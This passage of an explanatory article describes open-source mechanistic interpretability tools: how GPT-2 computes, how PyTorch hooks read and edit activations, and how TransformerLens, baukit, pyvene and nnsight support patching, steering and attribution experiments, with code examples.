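# Open-source tools and shared infrastructure for mechanistic interpretability

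## What interpretability software has to do

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers record the numbers inside the network while it processes an input, change some of them, and see how the output changes. Most of this work now studies language models, which predict how a text continues. Even a small language model has more than a hundred million learned numbers (its parameters, or weights), so every experiment depends on software that can locate a particular value at a particular point in the model's computation. Much of that software is shared. Researchers can use free libraries that expose a model's internal values, servers that run models too large for a university group's own machines, published collections of patterns that others have extracted from particular models, and websites for browsing those collections.

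### One prompt through GPT-2 Small

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and researchers still use its smallest version for demonstrations and replications because it runs on a laptop. GPT-2 is a transformer, like nearly all current language models, and far larger models share its basic structure.

Given the prompt "Hello world", GPT-2's tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation page gives the two numbers as 15496 and 995. Hugging Face is the company whose Transformers library (HF Transformers) holds the standard public code for most open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. Adding a space before "Hello" changes the first number to 18435, because the tokenizer counts a leading space as part of the word. Anyone comparing two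 prompts has to check for small differences like this.

The model looks up each token number in a table to get a vector, here a list of 768 numbers, and adds another vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the start of the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. Anthropic researchers described the architecture this way in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the AI company's online series of interpretability papers.

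GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, also called blocks, and each performs two steps:

$$x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(x)), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream and LN is layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size. Attention moves information between tokens. Each of its 12 heads computes a query, a key and a value for every token. The head compares each token's query with the keys of that token and the ones before it, and the strength of each match sets how much of the corresponding value to bring over. Information can therefore move from "Hello" to "World", but not back. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each token separately, widening the vector to 3,072 numbers, applying a nonlinear function and narrowing it back to 768. Modular's *Transformer block* tutorial points out that the stream has to stay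 768 wide for the 12 blocks to stack.

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix. This gives 50,257 scores, called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. The model does this at both positions, so it predicts what follows "Hello" as well as what follows "Hello world". To generate text, a program picks a token from the last prediction, appends it and runs the model again. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in which thirteen philosophy graduate students found the extra predictions confusing.

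Every value that the model computes is an activation. For this two-token prompt there are 13 states of the residual stream (one at the start and one after each layer), plus the queries, keys, values, attention weights and MLP values inside each layer. Training code has to keep many of these because it uses them to work out how to adjust the weights. Inference code, which only runs a finished model, can free layer 5's memory once layer 6 has its output. HF Transformers does keep the keys and values by default because they save work on the next token. It returns the states of the residual stream only if the user asks, and editing the returned states after the run doesn't change the prediction. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, explains that engineers usually optimise standard machine-learning software for training models, which is a different job from reverse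 engineering a trained one.

### A hook that reads and a hook that zeroes

Most open language models run on PyTorch, an open-source library that builds a network out of modules, such as one layer's MLP. A hook is a function that a user attaches to a point in a model; it runs when the computation reaches that point, and can read or replace the value there. PyTorch lets users attach hooks to modules that they did not write, so the following works on a downloaded GPT-2 without any editing of its code:

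```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

name = "openai-community/gpt2"
tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name)
inputs = tokenizer("Hello world", return_tensors="pt")
mlp = model.transformer.h[5].mlp      # the sixth layer; Python counts from 0

saved = {}
def read(module, args, output):
    saved["mlp"] = output.detach()    # keep a reference, change nothing

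handle = mlp.register_forward_hook(read)
normal = model(**inputs).logits
handle.remove()

def zero(module, args, output):
    return torch.zeros_like(output)   # replaces the real output

handle = mlp.register_forward_hook(zero)
changed = model(**inputs).logits
handle.remove()
```

After the first run, `saved["mlp"]` holds two vectors of 768 numbers, one per token. In the second run the MLP adds nothing to the residual stream, so the difference between `changed` and `normal` is the effect of removing it on this prompt. Without the `remove` calls, the hooks would stay attached and alter every later run.

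An intervention, meaning a deliberate change to a model's activations, can take only six lines of code. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. A hook in layer 16 sets three neurons to 10 at the last token of "The truth is the", and the model continues with "lie" instead of "truth".

Replacing a component's output with zero is crude, because if the component never outputs zero in normal use, the rest of the model receives input it would never otherwise get. Researchers often substitute the component's average output, or its output on a different prompt, and the choice can change the answer. Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *MURANO*, repeated a known experiment in which GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Earlier work had identified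 three attention heads that help to supply "Mary". When Makou and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output from a corrupted prompt, one head at a time, those three heads lowered the score of the right name relative to the wrong one more than any others did. When they replaced all three with average outputs, the score barely changed, from 3.484 to 3.520. Both results are correct, but either one alone would give a reader the wrong idea of how much the model depends on these heads.

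### Where hand-written hooks break down

The path `model.transformer.h[5].mlp` is particular to GPT-2. Llama's layers are under `model.model.layers`, and other families use different paths, so a script written for one model fails on the next. Worse, a script can run and give wrong results. Dumas (2025) reports in *nnterp* that in version 4.54 of HF Transformers, the layers of Llama and Qwen models began to return a bare tensor (an array of numbers) instead of a tuple containing one. Many interpretability experiments went wrong without any error message. Code that used `output[0]` to take the tensor out of the tuple would instead take the first prompt in the batch and keep running.

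Hooks can't reach some of the values a model computes. PyTorch runs hooks when a program calls a module, as *PyTorch hooks Part 2* explains, so a hook can read the module's inputs and outputs but not the values its code computes in between. Engineers merge operations for speed, which puts more values out of reach. In the GPT-2 code of vLLM, an open-source inference server that runs language models much faster than HF Transformers, one module computes the queries, keys and values together, and a single further call performs the attention. Fast attention routines don't return the attention weights, and Dumas notes that anyone who wants them has to switch to a slower implementation.

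Memory is the next limit. At GPT-2 Small's maximum of 1,024 tokens, with four bytes per number, the 13 states of the residual stream take about 41 megabytes. The attention weights take about 600 megabytes, and that figure quadruples whenever the prompt doubles in length. These figures are for one prompt through a very small model, so saving everything is infeasible at scale. A tool has to save only what the user requests, and preferably summarise it as the model runs. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of finding which tokens activate each neuron most strongly across millions of texts. A hook at each layer can keep a running list of the top ten, which is orders of magnitude faster than sending every activation back to the researcher.

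Finally, the model may not fit on one machine. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, a model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory for its weights, so it has to run across several computers. One layer's output may then be split across GPUs, and there is no obvious way to collect the pieces from a hook in a notebook. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also looked at 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing earns 25%. They suspect that engineering barriers are part of the reason, but they cannot separate these in their survey from cost or from the fact that small models are easier to understand.

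For years researchers wrote their own hooks for each experiment, though laboratories that trained large models could build better tools. Anthropic built Garcon, an internal tool that Elhage and colleagues describe. A researcher started a server for any of the company's models, connected to it from a notebook, and sent functions to named "probe points" such as `layers.4.mlp.post_activation`. The server ran one process per GPU and gathered the pieces automatically. Garcon took only about 1,000 lines of code, but it relied on Anthropic's existing systems, and the company published the design for other laboratories to imitate. By the end of 2021 Anthropic's interpretability team used Garcon for essentially all of its work, even on models small enough to run in a notebook, because a server with the model already loaded gave a first result sooner.

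Neel Nanda, one of Garcon's co-authors, left Anthropic to do independent research and found nothing comparable outside the company. He then wrote TransformerLens, an open library. In its documentation, he recalls being "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling" and credits Garcon's interface as the inspiration.

### The techniques that the tools support

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from a model's activations. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) uses a standard form, $P(\text{hazard} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is the residual stream at some layer, $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it.

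The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own final steps to an earlier layer, written $p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h))$ in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), to show which tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. Lincroft and colleagues caution that later layers may overwrite that prediction. *Interpretability without actionability* leaves the normalisation LN out of its formula, so even this simple technique has different versions under the same name.

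Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another, to test whether that activation carries the relevant information. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces one activation with the corresponding one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts to "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts.

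Steering adds a vector to a model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. The vector is often the average activation over one set of examples minus the average over a contrasting set. Makou and colleagues computed such a vector from true and false statements in LLaMA-2-13B, an older Meta model. Adding it while the model processed false statements moved the model's true-or-false judgement 88% of the way to its usual verdict on true ones, close to the 85% in the study they were reproducing. The terminology is loose here too, as *Interpretability without actionability* uses "patching" for an operation that adds a vector in this way.

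A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rebuild activations from a large set of units, called latents, of which only a few are active at once. Researchers hope that each latent will represent one recognisable concept, and they call it a feature if it does. A single one of the 768 numbers in GPT-2's stream seldom represents one concept. A transcoder uses the same kind of sparse units to predict a layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) describes this as extending the idea from representations to computation. Both kinds of network learn what is generally called a sparse dictionary.

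### The parts of the infrastructure

Interpretability tools depend on models that outsiders can download. A few of these models come with their training data and with checkpoints, the copies of the parameters that developers save during training. Instrumentation libraries such as TransformerLens and nnsight attach to the models and give their hook points usable names. Execution services run the largest models on shared GPUs and accept experiments over the network. Other groups train and publish sparse dictionaries, including Google DeepMind's large collection, Gemma Scope. Browsers such as the website Neuronpedia let people look through a dictionary without writing code, much as the older library Lucid let them look at what image models had learned. Benchmarks test whether interpretability methods find what their inventors claim they find.

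These parts depend on each other. A dictionary fits only the activations it was trained on, which come from one place in one model, so a library that computes slightly different activations can make the dictionary unreliable. Much of the daily work is translating between libraries. Researchers who combine several may have to match up their names for the same component and convert outputs between formats, which is why Makou and colleagues built Murano, a framework that chains interpretability operations together. They list seven kinds of operation that a study may need, from recording activations to training probes, and by their own comparison no other library covers all seven. Murano relies on nnterp and nnsight to access the model's internals and on SAELens to load the dictionaries.

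## TransformerLens and its move from rewritten to wrapped models

Nanda first released TransformerLens in 2022 under the name EasyTransformer. An early TransformerLens package page states the motive more strongly than the current documentation. It says that we have programs that can speak English at a human level and no idea how they work, and adds, "This offends me greatly".

When a user loaded GPT-2, TransformerLens downloaded the published weights, copied them into its own PyTorch transformer class, HookedTransformer, and ran that instead of Hugging Face's code. For more than three years, Nanda and the maintainers after him converted every model they supported to this class. Version 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, runs Hugging Face's code and attaches hook points to it. The two approaches can give different activations for the same model and prompt, so anyone comparing an old result with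 a new one needs to know how each works.

### One implementation for every model

HookedTransformer fixed two of the problems with hand-written hooks. The first was that names differed between models. In HookedTransformer, the input to the sixth layer is `blocks.5.hook_resid_pre` and that layer's attention weights are `blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern`, whether the model is GPT-2 or Llama, so a researcher could write an experiment once and run it on any supported model.

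The second was that PyTorch hooks miss values computed inside a module. Nanda controlled the code, so he could put a module wherever he wanted a hook. Each of the library's hook points is a tiny module that returns its input unchanged. For example, HookedTransformer passes the attention weights through one right after computing them, so PyTorch can run the user's function on them.

Most experiments need only two methods. `run_with_cache` runs the model once, records the value at every hook point, and returns the logits and a dictionary of the recorded values, called the cache. `run_with_hooks` takes pairs, each containing a hook point's name and a function. It attaches the functions for a single run and then removes them, so the user doesn't have to call `remove`.

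### A patching experiment from start to finish

This experiment uses the sentence about Mary and John from the previous section. In the clean prompt, John gives the drink, so the natural next word is "Mary". The corrupted prompt changes one word so that Mary gives the drink and the natural next word is "John". The experiment tests how much of that difference one vector in the middle of GPT-2 Small carries.

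```python
import torch
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer

torch.set_grad_enabled(False)         # no training, so no gradients
model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2")
clean = "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
corrupted = "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"
mary = model.to_single_token(" Mary")
john = model.to_single_token(" John")

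def diff(logits):                     # how far the model prefers Mary
    return (logits[0, -1, mary] - logits[0, -1, john]).item()

clean_logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(clean)
corrupted_logits = model(corrupted)

def patch(activation, hook):
    activation[:, 10] = cache[hook.name][:, 10]
    return activation

patched_logits = model.run_with_hooks(
    corrupted, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.8.hook_resid_pre", patch)])
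```

Position 10 is the second name in the sentence. Counting from zero, it would be position 9 without the beginning-of-text token that the library adds to the start of every prompt by default. The library adds this token because attention heads tend to use position 0 as a resting state, according to TransformerLens' reference page *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*. Most off-by-one errors in positions come from this default setting, according to the same page.

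The function `diff` subtracts the logit for "John" from the logit for "Mary". Suppose it gives 3 on the clean run, −1 on the corrupted run and 2 on the patched run (these are illustrative numbers, not measurements). Researchers usually rescale the result so that they can compare it across prompts:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{patched}-\text{corrupted}}{\text{clean}-\text{corrupted}} = \frac{2-(-1)}{3-(-1)} = 0.75$$

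Copying one vector of 768 numbers moved the model three quarters of the way back to its clean answer. A score of 0 means the patch did nothing. Scores can also fall outside 0 to 1. A patched difference of 4 would give 1.25, and a patch that pushed the model further towards "John" would give a negative score. If the model barely distinguishes the two prompts, the denominator is close to zero and the score is useless.

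A researcher would normally repeat this for every layer and position and plot the scores as a grid. Some entries follow from the architecture, so they are a good check on the code. The prompts are identical up to position 9 and information only moves forwards, so patching any of those positions gives exactly 0. At the start of the first layer, the prompts differ only at position 10, so patching there turns the corrupted run into the clean run and gives exactly 1. After the last layer, the prediction depends only on the final position, so patching position 10 gives 0. In between, attention heads copy the information about the second name to a later token, and the grid shows at which layers this happens.

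### What HookedTransformer did to the weights

By default, HookedTransformer also altered a model's weights while loading them, to make the model's internals easier to analyse without changing its predictions. The technical note *further comments* in the TransformerLens documentation gives the algebra.

Start with layer normalisation, which a transformer applies every time a component reads from the residual stream. It subtracts the mean of the vector, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned scale $w$ and adds a learned bias $b$. Writing vectors as rows, and leaving out the tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

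$$\hat{x} = \frac{x-\bar{x}\mathbf{1}}{\sigma(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{LN}(x) = \hat{x}\odot w + b$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the entries, $\sigma(x)$ their standard deviation, $\mathbf{1}$ a vector of ones, and $\odot$ multiplication entry by entry. The result always goes straight into a linear layer with some weights $W$ and bias $B$, so the two can merge:

$$(\hat{x}\odot w + b)\,W + B \;=\; \hat{x}\,\big(\mathrm{diag}(w)\,W\big) + \big(bW + B\big)$$

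The library stores $\mathrm{diag}(w)W$ as the new weights and $bW+B$ as the new bias. This is called folding, and it leaves a normalisation step that only centres and rescales. Everything except the division by $\sigma(x)$ is now linear, so a researcher can split the final residual stream into what each head and each MLP wrote, and calculate how much each piece raised the logit for "Mary". To handle the division, researchers usually treat $\sigma(x)$ as a constant for each token. TransformerLens recommends this except where the components under study make up a good part of the vector's length.

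The next step centres the weights that write to the stream. Every component that reads from the stream subtracts the mean first, so adding the same number to all 768 entries has no effect downstream. The library therefore removes the mean from whatever the embedding tables, attention layers and MLPs write. TransformerLens's explanation of why this is useful is "I have no idea!" The library also adjusts the weights that read from the stream. Because $\hat{x}$ always has mean zero, it can remove the part of each reading weight that would respond to the mean.

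Centring the unembedding relies on a property of softmax. Adding a constant $c$ to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of each probability by $e^c$, and the factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{\ell_i + c}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j + c}} = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

The library shifts all 50,257 logits equally so that they average zero. This changes the logits but not the probabilities or the difference between any two logits, such as the one in the patching experiment. Without this step, a component that raised every logit equally would look important despite having no effect on the prediction.

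In GPT-2, each attention head adds a learned bias to its values. Because a head's attention weights sum to 1, this bias adds the same vector to the head's output on every prompt. By default, the library also moves these constants out of the individual heads and into a single bias for the layer.

### The same predictions from different activations

These changes don't affect the model's probabilities in exact arithmetic, but they do change the activations that `run_with_cache` returns. The residual stream lacks its mean, each head's output its constant term, and the normalised vectors their learned scale and bias. A probe or steering vector computed from Hugging Face's activations may therefore not work on these.

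Patching gives the same result in the original and processed models, because the constants that processing removes are missing from both runs and the copied vector is compatible with the run that receives it. Replacing a head's output with its average also gives the same result. Setting a head's output to zero does not, because in the original model this also removes the head's constant bias, while in the processed model that bias is part of the layer's bias and remains. Two researchers could therefore zero the same head of GPT-2 on the same prompt and get different numbers, even if neither script has a bug.

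Rounding errors are a further complication. They matter most in mixture-of-experts models, where a small router network picks a few of many MLPs ("experts") to process each token. A slight error can make the router choose a different expert. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* advises users to skip the weight processing for these models or to use higher numerical precision.

Centring fails altogether for models that use RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation found in Llama and most other recent open-weight families. RMSNorm divides by the root mean square of the entries without subtracting their mean first. Take a stream with only three entries, $(4, 1, 1)$, whose centred version is $(2, -1, -1)$. Before the learned scale and bias:

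| Input | Layer normalisation | RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| $(4, 1, 1)$ | $(1.41, -0.71, -0.71)$ | $(1.63, 0.41, 0.41)$ |
| $(2, -1, -1)$ | $(1.41, -0.71, -0.71)$ | $(1.41, -0.71, -0.71)$ |

Layer normalisation gives the same result whether or not its input is centred first. With RMSNorm, centring changes the sign of the second and third entries, so centring the writing weights of a Llama model would change what the model computes. Centring the reading weights would also change it, because RMSNorm's output doesn't average zero. Folding the scale still works, because RMSNorm also ends by multiplying each entry by a learned number. Users of TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.weight_processing` module are therefore instructed to fold RMSNorm with the bias and centring options switched off.

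### The cost of rewriting each architecture

RMSNorm was one of many variations that made a single implementation hard to maintain. Newer models encoded position differently, shared one set of keys and values among several query heads, or moved normalisation to after the attention step. For each new architecture, somebody had to add the variation to HookedTransformer, write code to convert the weights, and check that the result matched the original.

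Bryce Meyer took over maintenance in 2024 and spoke to about a dozen users. Meyer's *TransformerLens 2.0* reports two main problems with models. Contributors were confused about how to add one, and the library's logits were hard to match to Hugging Face's. Automated tests covered the smallest model in each family, but the smallest Llama had seven billion parameters, too many for routine testing. According to TransformerLens' *Releases*, version 2.9.0 brought a number of models closer to their behaviour in Hugging Face Transformers and fixed a fault that made Bloom models produce "weird outputs" when they reused saved keys and values.

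Meyer listed three possible remedies. The library could wrap Hugging Face's models, accept plug-ins so that people could publish support for a model themselves, or build its configurations from reusable parts. He thought it "very likely" that none of these would be the eventual solution, but the project ended up choosing the first. It had a proof of concept by the time it sought funding for the work. On Manifund's *transformerlens bridge funding* page, the project promised that users could load any PyTorch model, including models in closed environments that never appear on Hugging Face, by writing one configuration file.

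### TransformerBridge

The wrapper in version 3.0 is called TransformerBridge. Jonah Larson, who had by then succeeded Meyer as lead maintainer, writes in *TransformerLens 3.0* (2026) that the old design was beautiful in theory, but that in practice every difference from Hugging Face's version was a potential source of bugs.

TransformerBridge uses Hugging Face's own code both to load a model and to run it. For each architecture, contributors now write an adapter that maps Hugging Face's module names to a short list of standard parts: embedding, attention, MLP, normalisation and block. For GPT-2, the adapter links `transformer.h` to `blocks` and `transformer.wte` to `embed`. The bridge then puts hook points with uniform names around each part. One adapter serves every model with that architecture, including the many fine-tuned versions, so 48 adapters could cover about 9,000 models at launch.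 Version 2.0 had supported roughly two dozen model families.

Loading a model now looks like this:

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
bridge.enable_compatibility_mode()    # optional: the old weight processing
logits, cache = bridge.run_with_cache("Hello world")
```

The optional line matters most to anyone with existing results, because it makes the bridge apply the folding and centring described above. By default, the bridge keeps the raw weights, so activations match Hugging Face's rather than those of earlier TransformerLens versions. The TransformerLens migration guide calls this the biggest change in behaviour. It is easy to miss because the rest of an old script keeps working. `run_with_cache` and `run_with_hooks` are unchanged, and old hook names such as `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre`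 still work as aliases for new ones such as `blocks.0.hook_in`. Much teaching material uses the old names, including the exercises of the ARENA course.

Compatibility mode cannot remove every difference between architectures. OLMo 2 normalises after attention instead of before it, so some of the old names return a different quantity in OLMo 2 than in GPT-2. For some DeepSeek models, which compress their keys and values, the bridge doesn't offer separate hook points for the inputs to queries, keys and values. Nvidia's Nemotron stores its normalisation scale as the difference from 1, so ordinary folding would multiply by the wrong number, and the model's adapter turns folding off.

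Wrapping also brings back the problem that hook points had solved, because the maintainers no longer control the code between one module and the next. Attention weights are again the most affected. The adapter for the Apertus model, listed in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package*, makes Hugging Face use its slower "eager" attention in component tests to match the bridge. For many architectures, the bridge recomputes the attention step in its own code so that users can hook the values inside it. Some model code is therefore still rewritten, and the old kind of bug can still occur. While adding Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 in summer 2026, contributors found that this code rotated the position encoding in the wrong pattern for that model and shifted its logits by up to 13.6. They recorded the fix in the change log of the project's code repository, TransformerLens'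 *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*. Larson's verification suite compares each adapter's outputs with those of the Hugging Face model to catch such errors.

### What was missing at launch, and what has followed

Version 3.0 shipped without HookedTransformer's options to split a model across several GPUs, load only its first few layers, or set the maximum prompt length. Larson's roadmap scheduled multi-GPU loading and support for models stored at reduced precision for the following three months. State-space models such as Mamba replace attention with a running summary of the text, and Larson called the adapters for them rough proofs of concept. The TransformerLens readme now lists 81 tests for the two Mamba adapters and reports outputs identical to Hugging Face's, but the main verification suite still skips these adapters because it is designed for transformers.

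Version 3.1.0 of TransformerLens was on the Python Package Index by early May 2026. By June, users could again specify a prompt length and a number of GPUs when loading a model, and contributors tested and repaired multi-GPU loading over the summer. The option to load only the first few layers had not returned. Users also cannot start a run from the middle of the model with a saved activation, because Hugging Face's code runs the loop over layers. HookedTransformer allowed this, which saves time when an experiment only changes late layers. According to the project, workarounds would either break when Hugging Face's code changed or corrupt the model's state.

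Coverage has grown quickly. Larson had planned a tool that would use Claude, Anthropic's language model, to draft adapters, and Claude Fable 5 is listed in the summer's change log as co-author of a large batch of them, covering models from the original 2018 GPT to Llama 4. Contributors tested many of the adapters on miniature models with the right architecture and random weights, an approach Meyer had suggested two years earlier for models too big to test. MiniMax-M2, which has over 100 billion parameters, is in the registry on the basis of such a test, and according to the log, the full model still needs checking on larger hardware. The library's support check reports "supported" and "verified" separately, and anyone planning an experiment on a large model should check whether it is verified.

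HookedTransformer itself still works throughout the 3.x releases, with a deprecation warning. TransformerLens' *Model Tables* says that the next major version will remove it.

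## nnsight, pyvene and baukit as wrappers around the original model

baukit, pyvene and nnsight have always loaded a model as its developers wrote it and attached PyTorch hooks to it, whereas TransformerLens only switched to running Hugging Face's own code in 2026. These three libraries can support an architecture without anyone rewriting it, and the activations are those of the published weights, without folding or centring. They differ mainly in how a researcher describes an experiment. baukit takes an ordinary Python function, pyvene takes a configuration, and nnsight takes a block of code that it runs in step with the model.

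### baukit

David Bau of Northeastern University released baukit in 2022. Its main tool is `Trace`, a context manager, which is an object that sets something up at the start of a Python `with` block and cleans it up at the end. With `Trace`, the hook experiment from the first section (reading GPT-2's sixth MLP, then zeroing it) becomes:

```python
from baukit import Trace

with Trace(model, "transformer.h.5.mlp") as ret:
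    normal = model(**inputs).logits
saved = ret.output

def zero(output):
    return torch.zeros_like(output)

with Trace(model, "transformer.h.5.mlp", edit_output=zero):
    changed = model(**inputs).logits
```

`Trace` finds a module by its path, attaches a hook, and removes the hook when the block ends, even after an error, so the user doesn't have to remember to call `remove`. By default, `ret.output` is the model's own tensor, not a copy, so if later code changes the tensor in place, the saved value changes too. Setting `clone=True` saves a copy instead. Setting `stop=True` ends the run after the chosen module, which saves time when the later layers aren't needed. `TraceDict` handles several modules at once.

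There is little else to learn in baukit, but users still have to use Hugging Face's module paths and check whether a module returns a tensor or a tuple. The experiment also exists only as Python functions on the researcher's machine. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, including Bau, point out that baukit therefore has no description of an experiment to send to a server holding a larger model.

### pyvene's interventions as configurations

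A pyvene user declares an intervention as data. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *pyvene*, make this the basis of their library because experiments that exchange activations between several runs took a lot of code in earlier tools. This example copies one vector from a sentence about Italy into a sentence about Spain:

```python
import pyvene as pv

_, tokenizer, gpt2 = pv.create_gpt2()
config = pv.IntervenableConfig({
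    "layer": 8,
    "component": "block_output",
    "intervention_type": pv.VanillaIntervention})
patched = pv.IntervenableModel(config, model=gpt2)

spain = tokenizer("The capital of Spain is", return_tensors="pt")
italy = tokenizer("The capital of Italy is", return_tensors="pt")
_, result = patched(spain, [italy], unit_locations={"sources->base": 3})
patched.save("./italy_into_spain/")
```

The base is the input whose run pyvene changes, and the source is the input that supplies the new value. Position 3 is the country's name, counting from zero. pyvene attaches one hook to save the vector during the source run and another to write it during the base run. `VanillaIntervention` replaces the old value with the new one. Other types add a vector or just collect activations for a probe. The last line saves the configuration to disk, and one more option uploads it to Hugging Face, where others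 can load it. Anyone who writes a new type of intervention also has to share its Python class.

pyvene can chain configurations. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the base is again "The capital of Spain is". pyvene first copies an activation for "language" from "The language of Spain is" into a run on "The capital of Italy is", then copies a later activation from that altered run into the base. The researchers hoped the model would behave as if the prompt were "The language of Italy is", and "Italian" was among its top five predictions. The demonstration uses a single prompt, but writing it with plain hooks would mean managing three runs and the order in which they affect each other.

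pyvene can also train an intervention. Copying a whole vector moves everything the layer has recorded at that position, and a researcher may want to find the part that holds one fact. Distributed Alignment Search, a method that Geiger and others published in 2023, learns which directions to copy. In the simplest case it learns a single direction $r$ of length 1. If $h_b$ is the base activation and $h_s$ the source activation, the new activation is

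$$h' = h_b + (r\cdot h_s - r\cdot h_b)\,r$$

Suppose activations had only two entries, with $h_b=(3,1)$, $h_s=(1,5)$ and $r=(0.6,0.8)$. The base's component along $r$ is 2.6 and the source's is 4.6, so the method adds $2r$ to the base, giving $(4.2, 2.6)$. The result has the source's component along $r$ and the base's component perpendicular to it. In the capitals example, training adjusts $r$ until the swap makes the model answer "Rome" to the question about Spain, while the model's weights stay fixed. In pyvene, the user changes the intervention type to `LowRankRotatedSpaceIntervention`, sets its dimension to 1 and writes a normal PyTorch training loop.

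Wu and colleagues used this to look for gender in Pythia-6.9B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. They gave it sentences like "Sarah walked because she", with 47 typically male names and 10 typically female ones, and trained both an intervention and a linear probe at every layer and position. The probe classified gender perfectly almost everywhere, but the intervention changed the pronoun at far fewer places. Wu and colleagues conclude that a probe can succeed on activations that don't affect the model's answer. That's a good reason to prefer interventions, but the probe's perfect score means little unless the probe is tested on new names. The model's activations have 4,096 entries, and in that many dimensions a linear probe can separate almost any 57 points, however they are labeled.

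pyvene works with any PyTorch model, including recurrent networks, which process a sequence by calling the same module once per step. An ordinary hook would run at every step. pyvene counts the calls and acts only at the step the user chose. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that support for complicated schemes costs speed, and they list scaling to several GPUs as future work.

### Code inside an nnsight trace

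nnsight comes from the team behind the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service based at Northeastern that runs large models for researchers. The examples here follow NDIF's *nnsight* package page for version 0.8.4, from November 2026. This is the same patching experiment about Mary and John that the previous section ran in TransformerLens:

```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

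model = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)
clean = "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
corrupted = "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"

with model.trace(clean):
    name = model.transformer.h[7].output[:, 9].save()

with model.trace(corrupted):
    model.transformer.h[7].output[:, 9] = name
    logits = model.output.logits[0, -1].save()
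```

The second name is at position 9 here because nnsight uses Hugging Face's tokenizer, which doesn't add a beginning-of-text token for GPT-2. The output of `h[7]`, the eighth layer, corresponds to `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre` in TransformerLens.

The model hasn't run when Python reaches the code inside each block, although the code looks as if it uses values that already exist. nnsight takes the code out of the block and runs it alongside the model, pausing whenever a line needs a value the model hasn't computed. In the second trace, the code pauses at its first line while the model computes layers 0 to 7. A hook then passes layer 7's output to the code, which overwrites position 9 and continues to the next line. That line needs the final logits, so the code pauses again while the model finishes with the altered vector. This is why NDIF's page describes the block as instructions for what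 to do when the model runs.

Variables created in a block normally disappear when it ends, but calling `.save()` on a value keeps it. Adding `remote=True` to `trace` runs the same code on NDIF's servers, in which case `.save()` also marks the value for sending back to the user. As in baukit, a saved value can be a reference to the model's own tensor. If the code saves a layer's output and then edits it in place, the saved value includes the edit, so a researcher who wants both versions needs to save a clone before the edit.

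**Several prompts.** A GPU is usually faster on one batch of prompts than on the same prompts one at a time. nnsight can batch prompts that need different treatment:

```python
with model.trace() as tracer:
    with tracer.invoke(clean):
        a = model.output.logits[0, -1].save()
    with tracer.invoke(corrupted):
        model.transformer.h[7].output[:, 9] = 0
        b = model.output.logits[0, -1].save()
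```

The model runs once on both prompts, and the code in each `invoke` block can access only its own rows of the batch. Here nnsight zeroes the vector in the second prompt and leaves the first unchanged. If prompts differ in length, nnsight pads the shorter ones on the left, so it is safer to count positions from the end than from the start.

**Gradients.** A gradient gives the effect of a tiny change in each entry of an activation. nnsight reads gradients in a nested block:

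```python
mary = model.tokenizer.encode(" Mary")[0]
john = model.tokenizer.encode(" John")[0]

with model.trace(corrupted):
    hidden = model.transformer.h[7].output
    logits = model.output.logits[0, -1]
    with (logits[mary] - logits[john]).backward():
        grad = hidden.grad.save()
```

One use for this is attribution patching, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues include among their examples. A full grid of patching results for this sentence has 12 layers and 14 positions, so it takes 168 patched runs. Attribution patching estimates all of them from one run on each prompt and one backward pass:

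$$\text{effect of patching} \approx (h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{corrupted}})\cdot \nabla_h\,(\ell_{\text{Mary}}-\ell_{\text{John}})$$

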